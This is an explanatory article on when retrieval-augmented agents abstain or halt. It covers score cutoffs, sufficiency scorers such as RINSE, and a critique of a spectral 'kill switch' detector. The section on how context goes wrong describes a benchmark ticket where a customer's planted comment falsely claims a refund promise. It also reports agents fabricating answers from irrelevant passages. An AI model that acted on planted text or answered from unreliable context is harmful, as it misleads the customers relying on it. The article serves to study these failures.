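# Kill-switch and abstention logic in retrieval-augmented generation agents

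## What does it mean for a retrieval agent to abstain or halt?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using passages from a document collection that are placed in its input. These passages are called its context. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. That knowledge stops at some date and leaves out most private documents. Passages fetched when a question arrives can supply what is missing, such as last week's news, a hospital's protocols or a shop's returns policy.

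Sometimes the context can't be trusted, and the system may do better to abstain or halt. To abstain is to decline to answer and tell the user that the needed information is lacking. To halt is to end the run. A model can sometimes choose to do either, but a kill switch is a rule outside the model's judgement that forces an abstention or a halt when a condition holds. Usually the condition compares a signal with a threshold. The signal is a quantity measured at run time that is meant to track whether the context is reliable. The signal and its threshold together make up a trigger.

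### One pass through the loop

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps in a loop, such as searching, reading and calling tools. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's support agent how long she has to return headphones for a refund. Under the shop's current policy, the right answer is 30 days from delivery.

The agent turns her message into a search query, perhaps "headphones refund period". A retriever scores the help centre's passages against the query by shared words, similarity of meaning or both, and returns the best few, often five or ten. Many systems then use another model, called a reranker, to reorder the list. The agent reads the passages, drafts an answer, and decides whether to send it, search again in different words, or call another tool, such as one that issues refunds. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes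 a working system of this kind, in which the model decides when to search and what to search for, and each document comes back with its web address, locale and source.

That freedom lets an agent recover from a poor search by trying another. But the agent also builds on its earlier conclusions. Noël (2025) argues in *Catching Contamination Before Generation* that checking only the finished output comes too late, because one corrupted step affects all the later ones.

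In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a customer who had relied on wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot gave the customer 90 days from ticketing to claim a reduced bereavement fare, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't prove that retrieval failed, though a retrieval agent could make the same mistake in several ways.

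### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

A web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page. Passage search has no equivalent, because it ranks whatever passages are in the index. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) points out that semantic search returns its best-ranked results even when better evidence lies outside the index. Suppose the shop never wrote a returns page. The query "headphones refund period" still brings back five passages, on topics such as the warranty, delivery times and gift cards. They share words and a topic with the question, and nothing marks them as a failure. Each may carry a score, but the score measures how closely the passage resembles the query, not whether it contains the answer.

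Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this gap by giving seven agents a search tool over 21 million Wikipedia passages and 557 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They ran each question twice, once with the index intact and once with a filter that removed the articles holding the answer, along with any other passage containing it. The filter made the question unanswerable from the available sources, but the tool still returned a full list of passages. On the Natural Questions part, the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 15.2% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Opus 5.5 on 0.4%. Of the answers that the agents made up, 65% copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages. This copying shows that the agents erred by treating whatever the tool returned as evidence, though the gaps in a company's files may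 look different from clean deletions from Wikipedia.

Tools that can return nothing are not much safer, because an empty result leaves open whether the data is absent or the query was wrong. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied data services that return zero rows and no error when an agent filters on a value outside the service's vocabulary. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty response. Such silent failures led to a false negative for the user in 41% of cases. Agents retried with a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none recovered the data. One agent dropped its filter and received 42,619,384 rows.

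### How context goes wrong

A silent miss is only one way for context to be unreliable. The table shows the headphone question under each condition.

| Condition | What the search brings back | The reply it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The current policy page, with 30 days for headphones | 30 days, which is right |
| Missing | Pages on the warranty, delivery and Bluetooth pairing | A guess, or the warranty period |
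| Partial | A page that puts headphones under "the standard period", without the page that sets it | A guess at the standard period |
| Misleading | A well-written help article with the wrong figure, 90 days | 90 days |
| Contradictory | Two undated pages, one with 30 days and one with 14 | Either figure |
| Out of date | Last year's policy page, with 60 days | 60 days |
| Planted | A customer's comment on the ticket, claiming that staff agreed to a refund at any time | A refund at any time |

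Partial context is easy to overlook because every passage in it can be relevant. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. A system with only the first passage can identify him but can't answer the question, and adding a passage about the film's awards doesn't help. A check that grades passages one at a time can accept insufficient context or reject sufficient context, because the two useful passages answer the question only together.

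Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call context "sufficient" if a plausible answer follows from it, whether or not that answer is true. The shop's erroneous 90-day article therefore counts as sufficient. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, deliberately creates such passages. In one example, Setiawan edits a passage that gives the singer Tami Lynn as the answer so that it gives Anne Archer instead, then places the edited copy among four passages that contain no answer. The copy reads as fluently as the original. Setiawan argues that detecting a missing answer requires judging sufficiency, while detecting a false one requires checking the facts. An agent that has only the 90-day article has nothing in its context to check it against.

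When sources disagree, it is less clear that the agent should abstain. Joren and colleagues allow that contradictory information can make context insufficient, which would point towards declining. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, would have the system answer in most such cases, in a way that depends on why the sources differ. They had expert annotators label the search results for 458 queries:

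- In 161 cases there was no conflict.
- In 115 the sources gave different but compatible answers, which a reply should combine.
- In another 115 the sources held opposing opinions or research findings, which a reply should lay out neutrally.
- In 62 some sources were out of date, and the newer ones should win.
- In 5 a source was plainly wrong, and the reply should ignore it.

If the shop allows 14 days for in-ear models and 30 for the rest, both pages are correct, and the agent should give both periods or ask which model the customer bought. Abstaining would withhold correct information. The tiny number of plainly wrong sources is not very reassuring, though. Cattan and colleagues chose queries from collections prone to particular kinds of conflict, and they note that modern search engines rank misleading pages lower, which a company's internal wiki probably doesn't do.

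Outdated passages can seriously harm a model's answers. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding an outdated passage beside the current one cut performance by at least 20%. With only the outdated passage, the models did worse than with no relevant passage at all, because without one they tended to admit they didn't know. Those models date from 2024, but *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports a similar weakness for facts about changing software. A plain RAG system gave the superseded value in 5 to 30% of cases when it could abstain and in 15 to 40% when it had to answer. The remedy in that work is to delete the old value before any search, which doesn't involve abstention. LinkedIn's system similarly limits each search to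 the latest snapshot of its documents.

Planted text is misleading text that somebody wrote for the agent to find. In one refund-desk task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent only has to write a short status update on a ticket, but the customer has left a comment there claiming that a staff member promised a full refund plus a discount. A person who plants text can reword it until it works, so a trigger tuned on accidental errors may not reliably catch it.

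### Three things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" for quite different kinds of stops. Noël applies the term to a single question. If every retrieved passage fails a check, the procedure returns an abstention, and the agent continues its run by rewording the query or looking for other evidence. In the headphone case, the customer would read that the agent can't find the refund period.

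In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) uses "kill switch" to mean something that stops the run. The controls include a step cap, a spending limit and a breaker for agents stuck in a repeating pattern. A support agent that keeps searching for a returns page the shop never wrote would eventually trigger one of these.

An operator can also switch off a deployed system, for example because the support agent has quoted 90 days to several hundred customers. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, uses "kill switch" for the means by which an organisation rapidly shuts down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event, as refineries and chemical plants do. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced AI Kill Switch, a product that controls access to AI models. The subject here is abstaining on a question and halting a run, both in response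 to bad context.

Even those distinctions can blur once an agent has tools that change things. An agent might have the correct refund period and still have reason not to issue a particular refund. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, separates scenarios that arise before execution from those that arise at run time. In run-time scenarios, an agent may need to stop partway through a task that looked safe to start.

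### Four outcomes

The headphone question can end in four ways. The agent can correctly answer 30 days or wrongly answer 90 days. It can abstain when it had no means of answering correctly, which is a right abstention. Or it can abstain when it could have answered correctly, with the policy page in its context, which is a false abstention. To determine whether a model could have answered correctly, Setiawan counts false abstentions only on questions that the same model answers correctly when every passage supports the answer. This avoids penalizing a weak model for declining questions it would have got wrong anyway.

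A trigger's errors don't correspond neatly to these outcomes. In a missed detection, the context is unreliable and the trigger does not fire, but the answer may still be right. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers from the index for the Natural Questions set, Opus 5.5 with the ordinary search tool gave a wrong or hedged reply 52.9% of the time and a correct answer from memory 41.6% of the time.

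Researchers disagree about whether to count those correct replies as successes. Joren and colleagues would, because their ideal system answers whenever the context and the model's parametric knowledge together suffice. Chandradevan and colleagues treat abstention as the desired result on such questions. Setiawan is stricter about misleading context and counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one, because the benchmark tests whether the model detects the bad passage. The lenient standard seems sensible for stable public facts, but it makes little sense for a refund period that the shop set last month, because a correct answer from memory would be luck.

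The outcomes also differ in how harmful they are. Ouyang and colleagues score a right answer 1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half. But they score right and false abstentions both as zero, so their scale can't be used to tell whether a system declines too often. Noël notes that a missed detection may be catastrophic in medicine or finance, whereas needless rejections do more harm in exploratory work.

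### Three moments to step in

A trigger can act before generation, while the model reads, or after a draft exists. Before generation, a check has only the question and the passages. Chen and colleagues' scorer works this way. If it finds that the warranty pages don't answer the headphone question, the system skips the draft and can search again, widen the search to the live web, or abstain. This kind of sufficiency check suits missing and partial context, but the 90-day article would pass it.

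A check can measure the model's internal activity while the model reads. Noël's method pairs each passage with a statement and looks in the model's early layers for a pattern that accompanies contradiction between the two. This requires access to that activity, which companies selling a model through an API generally don't provide.

Once a draft exists, the check can examine a specific claim, such as "90 days". It can look for a passage that supports the claim. It can also ask the model the question again without any passages and compare the two answers, as one of Setiawan's policies does. By then the system has already spent compute generating the draft, and the check still has to finish before the reply goes out or the refund tool runs.

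## How can a system tell, before answering, that the passages are not enough?

The fastest checks before generation reuse the scores the retriever computed while ranking. Others take longer because they run a second model over the text.

### The top score

The simplest trigger is a cutoff on the scores that the search step gives to passages. If even the best passage scores below the cutoff, the system abstains. The scores may come from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives a passage credit for each query word it contains, with more credit for rare words. They may also come from an embedding model, which turns the query and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores a passage by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the query's. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes cutoffs as common in production systems and notes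 that the popular toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex filter passages with fixed similarity thresholds.

A high retrieval score only means that a passage resembles the query. A shop's warranty page may mention headphones, refunds and a two-year period, and so score higher for "headphones refund period" than a policy page that reads "Send items back within 30 days". Scores also aren't comparable between queries. BM25 adds up a score for each query word, so a long query tends to get higher scores than a short one, even when the passages are no more relevant.

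Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, tested cutoffs on the searches that coding agents run to find the files they need in a repository, a project's collection of source files. The July 2026 benchmark has 345 queries with at least one known useful file and another 50 for which the right response is to return nothing. Those 50 come from real bug reports whose cause lay outside the repository, such as a fault in an external library or a user's mistake. Qin and Xie set each cutoff on some repositories and tested it on others. They counted a success when the system correctly returned nothing or put a useful file in its top 20.

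| Scoring method | Success if it never abstains | Success with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching, with bonuses for file paths | 49.9% | 29.4% |
| Jina code embeddings | 48.9% | 33.4% |
| BM25 | 46.3% | 22.0% |

All three methods did worse with a cutoff than without one. The Jina embeddings, for example, rejected 94% of the 50 unanswerable queries but let through only 37.7% of the answerable ones.

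Part of this damage comes from how Qin and Xie chose the cutoffs. They gave the answerable and unanswerable groups equal weight, although only 13% of the queries were unanswerable, so abstaining could hurt on far more queries than it could help. A laxer cutoff would have done less harm, but it wouldn't have made the keyword method useful, because that method's top score separated the two groups no better than chance.

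Qin and Xie also made 32 artificial cases by pairing a bug report with the wrong repository. With these mixed in, a cutoff appeared to help the keyword method, raising its score from 46.1% to 49.6%. But the cutoff rejected all 32 artificial cases and only 34% of the real ones. A developer who tests a cutoff on obviously mismatched questions could easily conclude that it works.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes the same weakness in an assistant that retrieves medical text for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. No similarity cutoff kept the relevant passages while removing the irrelevant ones. Only about 20% of the retrieved passages were relevant. A cutoff of 0.50 kept 90% of the relevant passages, but just 26% of all the passages it kept were relevant.

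### The shape of the score list

Information-retrieval researchers have long tried to estimate how well a search went without having people judge the results, a task they call query performance prediction. Many of their methods look at how the scores fall off down the list and ignore how high the top score is.

Suppose two searches each return a best passage with a score of 0.85, but the 25th passage scores 0.60 in the first search and 0.82 in the second. The steep drop in the first suggests that the retriever found something that stands out from the rest. The nearly flat scores in the second suggest that many passages are on roughly the right topic but none stands out.

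If the scores in order are s₁, s₂ and so on down to sₖ, and σ is their standard deviation, some common measures are:

- Score gap: s₁ − sₖ
- Normalised query commitment: σ divided by the mean absolute score
- Linearised magnitude and variance: s₁ × σ

In the example, the gap is 0.25 for the first search and 0.03 for the second, but a cutoff on the top score would treat both searches the same.

Holdcroft and colleagues compared such measures with the top score across 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if the results included at least one relevant document, and reported how often each measure ranked a successful search above a failed one. This figure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On BRIGHT, a set of queries that require logical reasoning, the top score's AUROC was only 0.520 to 0.611, depending on the retriever. Score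 gap and the product s₁ × σ raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 for embedding-based retrievers, and the choice of shape measure made much less difference than whether one was used.

The score gap is a better signal than the top score, which is weak, and it uses only numbers the retriever has already produced. Its effect on answers was modest, though. Holdcroft and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.6-27B answer 1,384 BRIGHT questions from the top five documents of each retriever. It was right 63.5% of the time when it answered everything, 68.8% when it answered only the half of the questions with the largest score gaps, and 64.5% when it answered only the half with the highest top scores. A system would therefore have to decline half the questions to gain about five points of accuracy.

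Finding one relevant document is also a weak test. For the question of when the director of *Parasite* was born, a passage that only names the director would pass. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) uses a stricter test for multi-hop questions, which need several facts from different passages. It counts a search as successful only if the top five passages include every passage that the dataset marks as necessary. The confidence score comes from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of up to nine features into a probability. These features include the top score, the margin between the best two passages, and the number of words in the question.

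On 514 test questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset built on Wikipedia, the search missed a necessary passage 39.5% of the time. For the half with the highest confidence scores, the rate was 20.6%. But Bacellar found that no single feature was best across the five combinations of dataset and retrieval method. On one of them, question length alone did as well as the full score. Longer questions tend to need more hops, so length can predict failure, but it can't show whether a particular search found the evidence. A score that relies on length may stop working when users phrase their questions differently.

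*Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) applies the score-based approach to images of document pages rather than plain text. Features of the score distribution gave the best balance of speed and quality among the methods compared.

### Reading the question and passage together

A cross-encoder is a model that takes a query and a passage as one input and outputs a score. An embedding retriever encodes the two separately and can only compare the resulting vectors. Because a cross-encoder processes the words of both at once, it can detect that a warranty page covers repairs when the customer asked about refunds. Many rerankers are cross-encoders, so a system may already have these scores.

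Developers mostly train cross-encoders to judge relevance, which makes them unreliable for judging sufficiency. *TASR* (2026) describes a rule for deciding when a system that searches repeatedly should stop and answer. Adding a cross-encoder's score as another reason to stop lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 4 to 14 points. The score triggered a stop in the first round on nearly every question, because the passages were on topic even when the model's current answer was wrong. Chandradevan and colleagues tried four triggers in their search tool, including a cross-encoder, and found that all four fell well short of a perfect detector.

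### What "sufficient" means

A system should check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, rather than whether they are relevant to it. Joren and colleagues say that a question Q and context C have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C".

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to that kind of question. If the question asks for a birthplace, A′ has to be a location. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on a live question. Entailment differs because it is a test of whether the text supports a particular answer.

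For multi-hop questions, Joren and colleagues let the reader combine facts but not invent the links between them. If the context only gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, it isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Context can also be sufficient for an ambiguous question if it separates the possible meanings and answers the question under each one. In the paper's example, the question is what sport Mia plays, and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This context is sufficient because a reply can cover both. Context that gives the shop's 14 days for in-ear headphones and 30 days for other models would be sufficient for the same reason.

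Sometimes the question is clear but the context is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would. By this standard, two undated policy pages that give 14 and 30 days for the same headphones are insufficient, because nothing in them shows which period applies.

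To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues used language models to label question and context pairs, and compared the results with human labels on 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87% without the example. FLAMe, a smaller model built for rating text, agreed 88% of the time. Checking whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the context matched the human labels 81% of the time, but a live system can't use this check because it doesn't have the correct answer.

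This result is from 2024, on models that are now old, and the sample is small. With 115 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A cheaper version may also have trouble with long contexts, as FLAMe did. Its input window was small, so Joren and colleagues split each context into chunks and called the whole sufficient if any one chunk was. That procedure misses cases where the needed facts lie in different chunks.

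The Gemini rater's results also raise doubts about the datasets that researchers use to measure retrieval. The rater classified 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions as having insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies supporting passages for each one. Some of those classifications will be wrong, but a search can still return every passage that a dataset marks as necessary and leave the question unanswerable. This makes scores like Bacellar's harder to interpret.

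A model can answer correctly even when the context is insufficient. The models that Joren and colleagues tested did so in 35 to 62% of such cases, from memory, by inference or by luck. The researchers therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence rather than abstaining on the label alone.

### RINSE

Sending every question to a large model for a sufficiency label takes time and money. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced RINSE, a scorer that runs on one local graphics processor and generates no text. It adds the scores of three smaller components, which they call readers.

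The content reader checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four subword tokens and finds the best match for each window across the passages. The match score depends on shared words, with more weight on rare ones, and on a small reranker's score. The reader uses the full distribution of match scores, so it can detect one uncovered part even if the rest match well.

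The span reader is a small question-answering model that Chen and colleagues trained to choose either a stretch of a passage as the answer or a "no answer" option. For each passage, it subtracts the "no answer" score from the score of the best stretch. The span reader's score is the highest result across the passages.

The latent reader is for passages that provide enough evidence only when combined. It feeds the question and the five most relevant passages into Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and records the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, partway through processing. Chen and colleagues used training examples to calculate the average difference between the states for sufficient and insufficient passages. The reader measures how far a new state lies in the direction of that difference.

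The three raw scores are on different scales. They also tend to rise with the number of passages, since a larger set offers more chances of a good match. RINSE corrects for both before adding the scores. For a question q and a set of passages E, with the sum running over the three readers r, the formula is:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

Here hᵣ is a reader's raw score, and |E| is the number of passages. The term cᵣ(|E|) is the raw score that the reader typically gives to a set of that size:

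cᵣ(|E|) = αᵣ + βᵣ log(1 + |E|)

The constants αᵣ and βᵣ come from a line fitted to the training data. The logarithm makes each extra passage count for less than the one before. The mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ of the corrected training scores then put the three readers on a common scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the span reader gives a raw score of 5, with μ = 0 and σ = 2. If the set has 20 passages and sets of that size typically score 3, the reader contributes (5 − 3) / 2 = 1 to the total. If the set has two passages and sets of that size typically score 1, it contributes (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. The same raw score counts for more in the smaller set because fewer passages give fewer chances of a high score. For sets larger than any in training, the straight line overcorrected the span and latent readers' scores, so Chen and colleagues estimated a separate curve by padding training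 examples with passages from other questions.

### The *Parasite* question

Chen and colleagues build their tests by starting with a question that the passages can answer, then changing the passages or the question so that the passages are no longer sufficient. The table shows the changes for their question "When was Parasite's director born?" The birth-year passage gives 1969, and the award passage mentions 2019.

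| Version | Question | Passages | Sufficient? | Cue that could give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | Director, birth year | Yes | None |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | Director | No | Fewer passages |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | Director, award | No | Patterns in the wording of the passages |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | Director, birth year | No | Wording of the question |

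The substituted version shows why one reader isn't enough. The award passage names the film and contains a year, so the span reader might accept "2019" as the answer to a "when" question. The content reader is more likely to detect that the answer is missing, because neither passage mentions a birth. In the question swap, the span reader is the more reliable one, because it should find no place name even though almost every word of the question still has a match in the passages. In the original version, the passage with the birth year never mentions *Parasite*, so only a reader that takes both passages together can connect the year to the film.

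The test results are consistent with this explanation. On NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories with key articles deleted, the span reader scored close to chance because the remaining articles were full of plausible names and dates. The content reader alone did better on NeoQA than the combined score. But a deployed system can't identify in advance which kind of gap it will encounter, and the combined score had the best average across all the datasets.

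### How well RINSE does

Chen and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the scorer gives the sufficient version of an example a higher score than the insufficient version. A tie counts as half, and chance is 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets. The best of ten earlier methods, the relevance component of a system called Self-RAG, averaged 0.746. GPT-6 Luna, the frontier model they queried through an API with the instructions from Joren and colleagues, averaged 0.784.

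The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna, which returned only a yes or a no. It therefore gave both sides the same label in 26 to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and got half a point for each tie. A version that returned a graded score might close the gap.

RINSE scored lowest on SQuAD 2.0, at 0.684, compared with 0.799 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.752 for Self-RAG. For this dataset, annotators read a passage and wrote questions that it appears to answer but doesn't. RINSE's low score matters for a help centre, where a customer's question often shares vocabulary with the wrong article.

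Chen and colleagues also tried passages that real retrievers had returned. They collected 3,149 questions for which only one of two retrievers had found all the supporting passages. RINSE picked the better set with an accuracy of 0.813, compared with 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.674 for Self-RAG.

Speed is where RINSE has the clearest advantage over a large model. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question at the median on one Nvidia A100. The slowest 5% of questions took 603 milliseconds or more, mostly because of the reranker. Accuracy also slips as irrelevant passages pile up. After Chen and colleagues added 20 passages from other questions to both sides of every pair, the average fell from 0.847 to 0.804, and on one dataset, IIRC, it fell from 0.925 to 0.790. (They also re-sorted the passages for this test, which is why the starting average differs slightly from the main result.)

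### How a test can give the answer away

Testing any of these signals requires examples of insufficient context, and some ways of making them produce examples that are too easy to detect. The simplest method is to pair a passage with a question about something else. Chen and colleagues showed on SQuAD 2.0 that merely counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage can then score 0.993. The same count scored 0.573, barely above chance, against unanswerable questions that annotators wrote about the passage. The wrong-repository cases in *Agent Retrieval Bench* inflated the keyword method's score in much the same way.

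Deleting passages leaves a different clue, because the insufficient set gets smaller. In IIRC, where evidence sets vary in size from question to question, predicting sufficiency from the number of passages alone scored 0.891. The Wikipedia experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this clue by using full lists.

Replacing a passage with a distractor keeps the number of passages constant, but the distractor may stand out. In HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset, the distractors typically covered 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, against 44.8% for the passages they replaced. A scorer could get 0.941 using only the lowest coverage among the passages. Adding the same 20 passages to both the original and altered sets hid that clue. A classifier given the passages but not the question still scored 0.743, so other differences remained.

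RINSE's own results look weaker once Chen and colleagues control for such clues. On IIRC, RINSE scored 0.926 overall and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.813, but among pairs with equal numbers of passages they scored 0.773 and 0.774. On HotpotQA, RINSE fell from 0.853 to 0.776 among pairs with the same lowest coverage, though it kept its lead. The matched pairs may be harder, since GPT-6 Luna's scores fell too. But RINSE's large lead on IIRC is probably due in part to how the dataset was built.

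Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show how well a trigger works with a fixed threshold. The test compares two versions of related material, but a live system gets only one set of passages and has to compare its score with the threshold. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing RINSE in front of 12 language models that were already instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer. The share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% on average, but the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

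Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval fails. The test had equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient cases. If 900 of every 1,000 questions came with sufficient passages, a system with the same rates would prevent about 12 answers based on insufficient passages and block about 70 based on sufficient ones, some of which would have been wrong anyway.

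## Can the model's internal activity reveal contradictory context as it reads?

RINSE's latent reader measures a small model's internal state to judge whether passages are sufficient. Other detectors use similar measurements to look for contradictions. The spectral kill switch, which Noël proposed in November 2025, needs no training and produces its result before the model writes anything. But it has little empirical support, and a gap in the published algorithm lets an agent answer with no evidence. Detectors trained on labelled examples have more support, at least for open models, whose internal activity a developer can record.

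### From attention to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. Each layer in turn updates these vectors. In each layer, attention weights set how much a token's update draws on that token and on each earlier one. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights.

Noël's check runs on a prompt that contains one passage and one statement, such as "Customers have 30 days to return headphones". It treats the tokens as points in a network and the attention weights as the strengths of the connections between them. It then measures how sharply a value attached to each token changes across strong connections:

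1. Average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix A. Then average A with its transpose, so that each connection has the same strength in both directions: Ã = ½(A + Aᵀ).
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) Ã D^(−1/2). Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's total connection strength.
3. Find the eigenvectors u₁ to u_T of L, where T is the number of tokens. Each is a pattern of values across the tokens, and its eigenvalue, between 0 and 2, acts as a frequency. Low-frequency patterns change little between strongly connected tokens, and high-frequency patterns change a lot.
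4. Take one number per token, such as the length of its vector, as the signal x. The power at each frequency is Pₖ = ⟨uₖ, x⟩², which measures how much of that pattern the signal contains.
5. Divide the power in the K highest frequencies by the total. This is the high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER:

HFER = (P_{T−K+1} + … + P_T) / (P₁ + … + P_T)

The final score is the average HFER over layers 2 to 5.

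Suppose there are two tokens, and each attends equally to itself and the other. Every entry of Ã is then ½, and the two patterns are (1, 1)/√2, with frequency 0, and (1, −1)/√2, with frequency 1. If the signal is (3, 1), the powers are (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 and (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. If we count the upper half of the frequencies as high, HFER is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. A signal of (2, 2) would give 0 because it is the same at both tokens.

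The ratio depends on the attention as well as the signal. In the models Noël tested, a token can't attend to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token still splits its attention evenly, the same signal (3, 1) gives a ratio of about 0.11.

The ratio also depends on how many frequencies count as high. Noël's definition sets K to a fraction κ of the number of tokens but does not specify κ. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), which applies HFER to sequences of numbers, sets κ to one half.

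### The test on 118 statements

Noël tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, with 118 statements. In one example, the context places an invented person, Yara, in an invented coastal town. The statement then either confirms that she lives on the coast or contradicts it. A second condition used real people and places, and a third gave the statements with no context.

| Condition | HFER, true statements | HFER, false statements | AUROC |
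|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names, with context | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1.000 |
| Familiar names, with context | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1.000 |
| No context | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.497 |

Scores varied little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The separation disappeared without context, which suggests HFER reflected the relation between statement and context, not whether the names were familiar.

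Noël turns the score into three zones. A score of at least 0.30 means the passage supports the statement, a score of 0.15 or less means it contradicts the statement, and anything in between is uncertain. Statements with no context scored about 0.51, so they would count as supported. This is a serious problem for retrieval, where many passages are irrelevant to the statement. Noël didn't test irrelevant passages, but if they behave like missing context, the kill switch would accept the warranty page as support for any refund period.

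The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Noël states that the average HFER of LLaMA-3.2-1B over layers 2 to 5 was 0.0351 lower for contradicted statements than for supported ones, but the table implies a gap of about 0.47, 13 times as large. Noël's workshop poster includes both figures without explaining the difference. They may come from different sets of statements or different versions of the measure. But if supported statements score 0.52 and the true gap is 0.035, contradicted ones would average about 0.485, well above both thresholds, and the kill switch would almost never fire.

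The poster gives only small average differences for the other two models, 0.025 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.020 for Phi-3-Mini. These may be real effects, but they don't show that either model has a gap wide enough to make a threshold easy to set.

Noël proposes calibrating the thresholds for each model on about 20 labelled pairs of passages and statements. The procedure finds the cutoff that best separates the two groups, then adds a margin on each side equal to the 15th percentile of the scores' distances from the cutoff. About 15% of the pairs should therefore land in the uncertain zone. Yet with scores clustered around 0.52 and 0.05, the published uncertain zone, from 0.15 to 0.30, would be empty, so the published thresholds don't seem to come from this procedure. Twenty pairs are also very few. Even if a cutoff catches ten out of ten contradicted pairs, its true miss rate could plausibly be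 as high as 26%.

### What the theorem proves

Noël proves that no rule based on HFER makes fewer errors than a single threshold, assuming a higher score is never weaker evidence of support than a lower one. Formally, the ratio f₁(z)/f₀(z) must never fall as z rises, where f₁(z) is the probability density of a score z among supported statements and f₀(z) is the density among contradicted ones.

This standard statistical result holds for any signal that meets the assumption, but it doesn't show that HFER meets it. If some contradictions pushed the score very low and others very high, the best rule would need two cutoffs. The theorem also treats a missed detection as no worse than a false abstention.

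One supporting lemma, which gives a lower bound on HFER based on how much the signal varies across connections, is wrong as stated. For three connected tokens, with only the highest frequency counted as high, a signal with some power at the middle frequency and none at the highest has an HFER of zero, but the lemma's lower bound is above zero. The threshold theorem doesn't depend on this lemma, but Noël uses it to help explain why the signal should work.

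### A gap in the algorithm

Noël's algorithm for a retrieval agent has five steps:

1. Retrieve several passages for the question.
2. Pair each passage with a statement and compute the HFER.
3. Keep the passages that score at least 0.30.
4. If none remain and the highest score is 0.15 or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise, answer using the passages kept.

The table applies these steps to some invented scores.

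| Scores | Passages kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.05 | Two | Answers from two passages |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.05 | None | Abstains |
| 0.22, 0.06, 0.05 | None | Answers from no passages |
| 0.52, 0.05, 0.05 | One | Answers from one passage and drops two that contradict the statement |

When the passages score 0.22, 0.06 and 0.05, the agent keeps none of them because none reaches 0.30. It doesn't abstain either, because 0.22 is above 0.15. It therefore answers from its parametric knowledge alone, which the kill switch should prevent. The version for a 2026 AAAI workshop contains the same rule.

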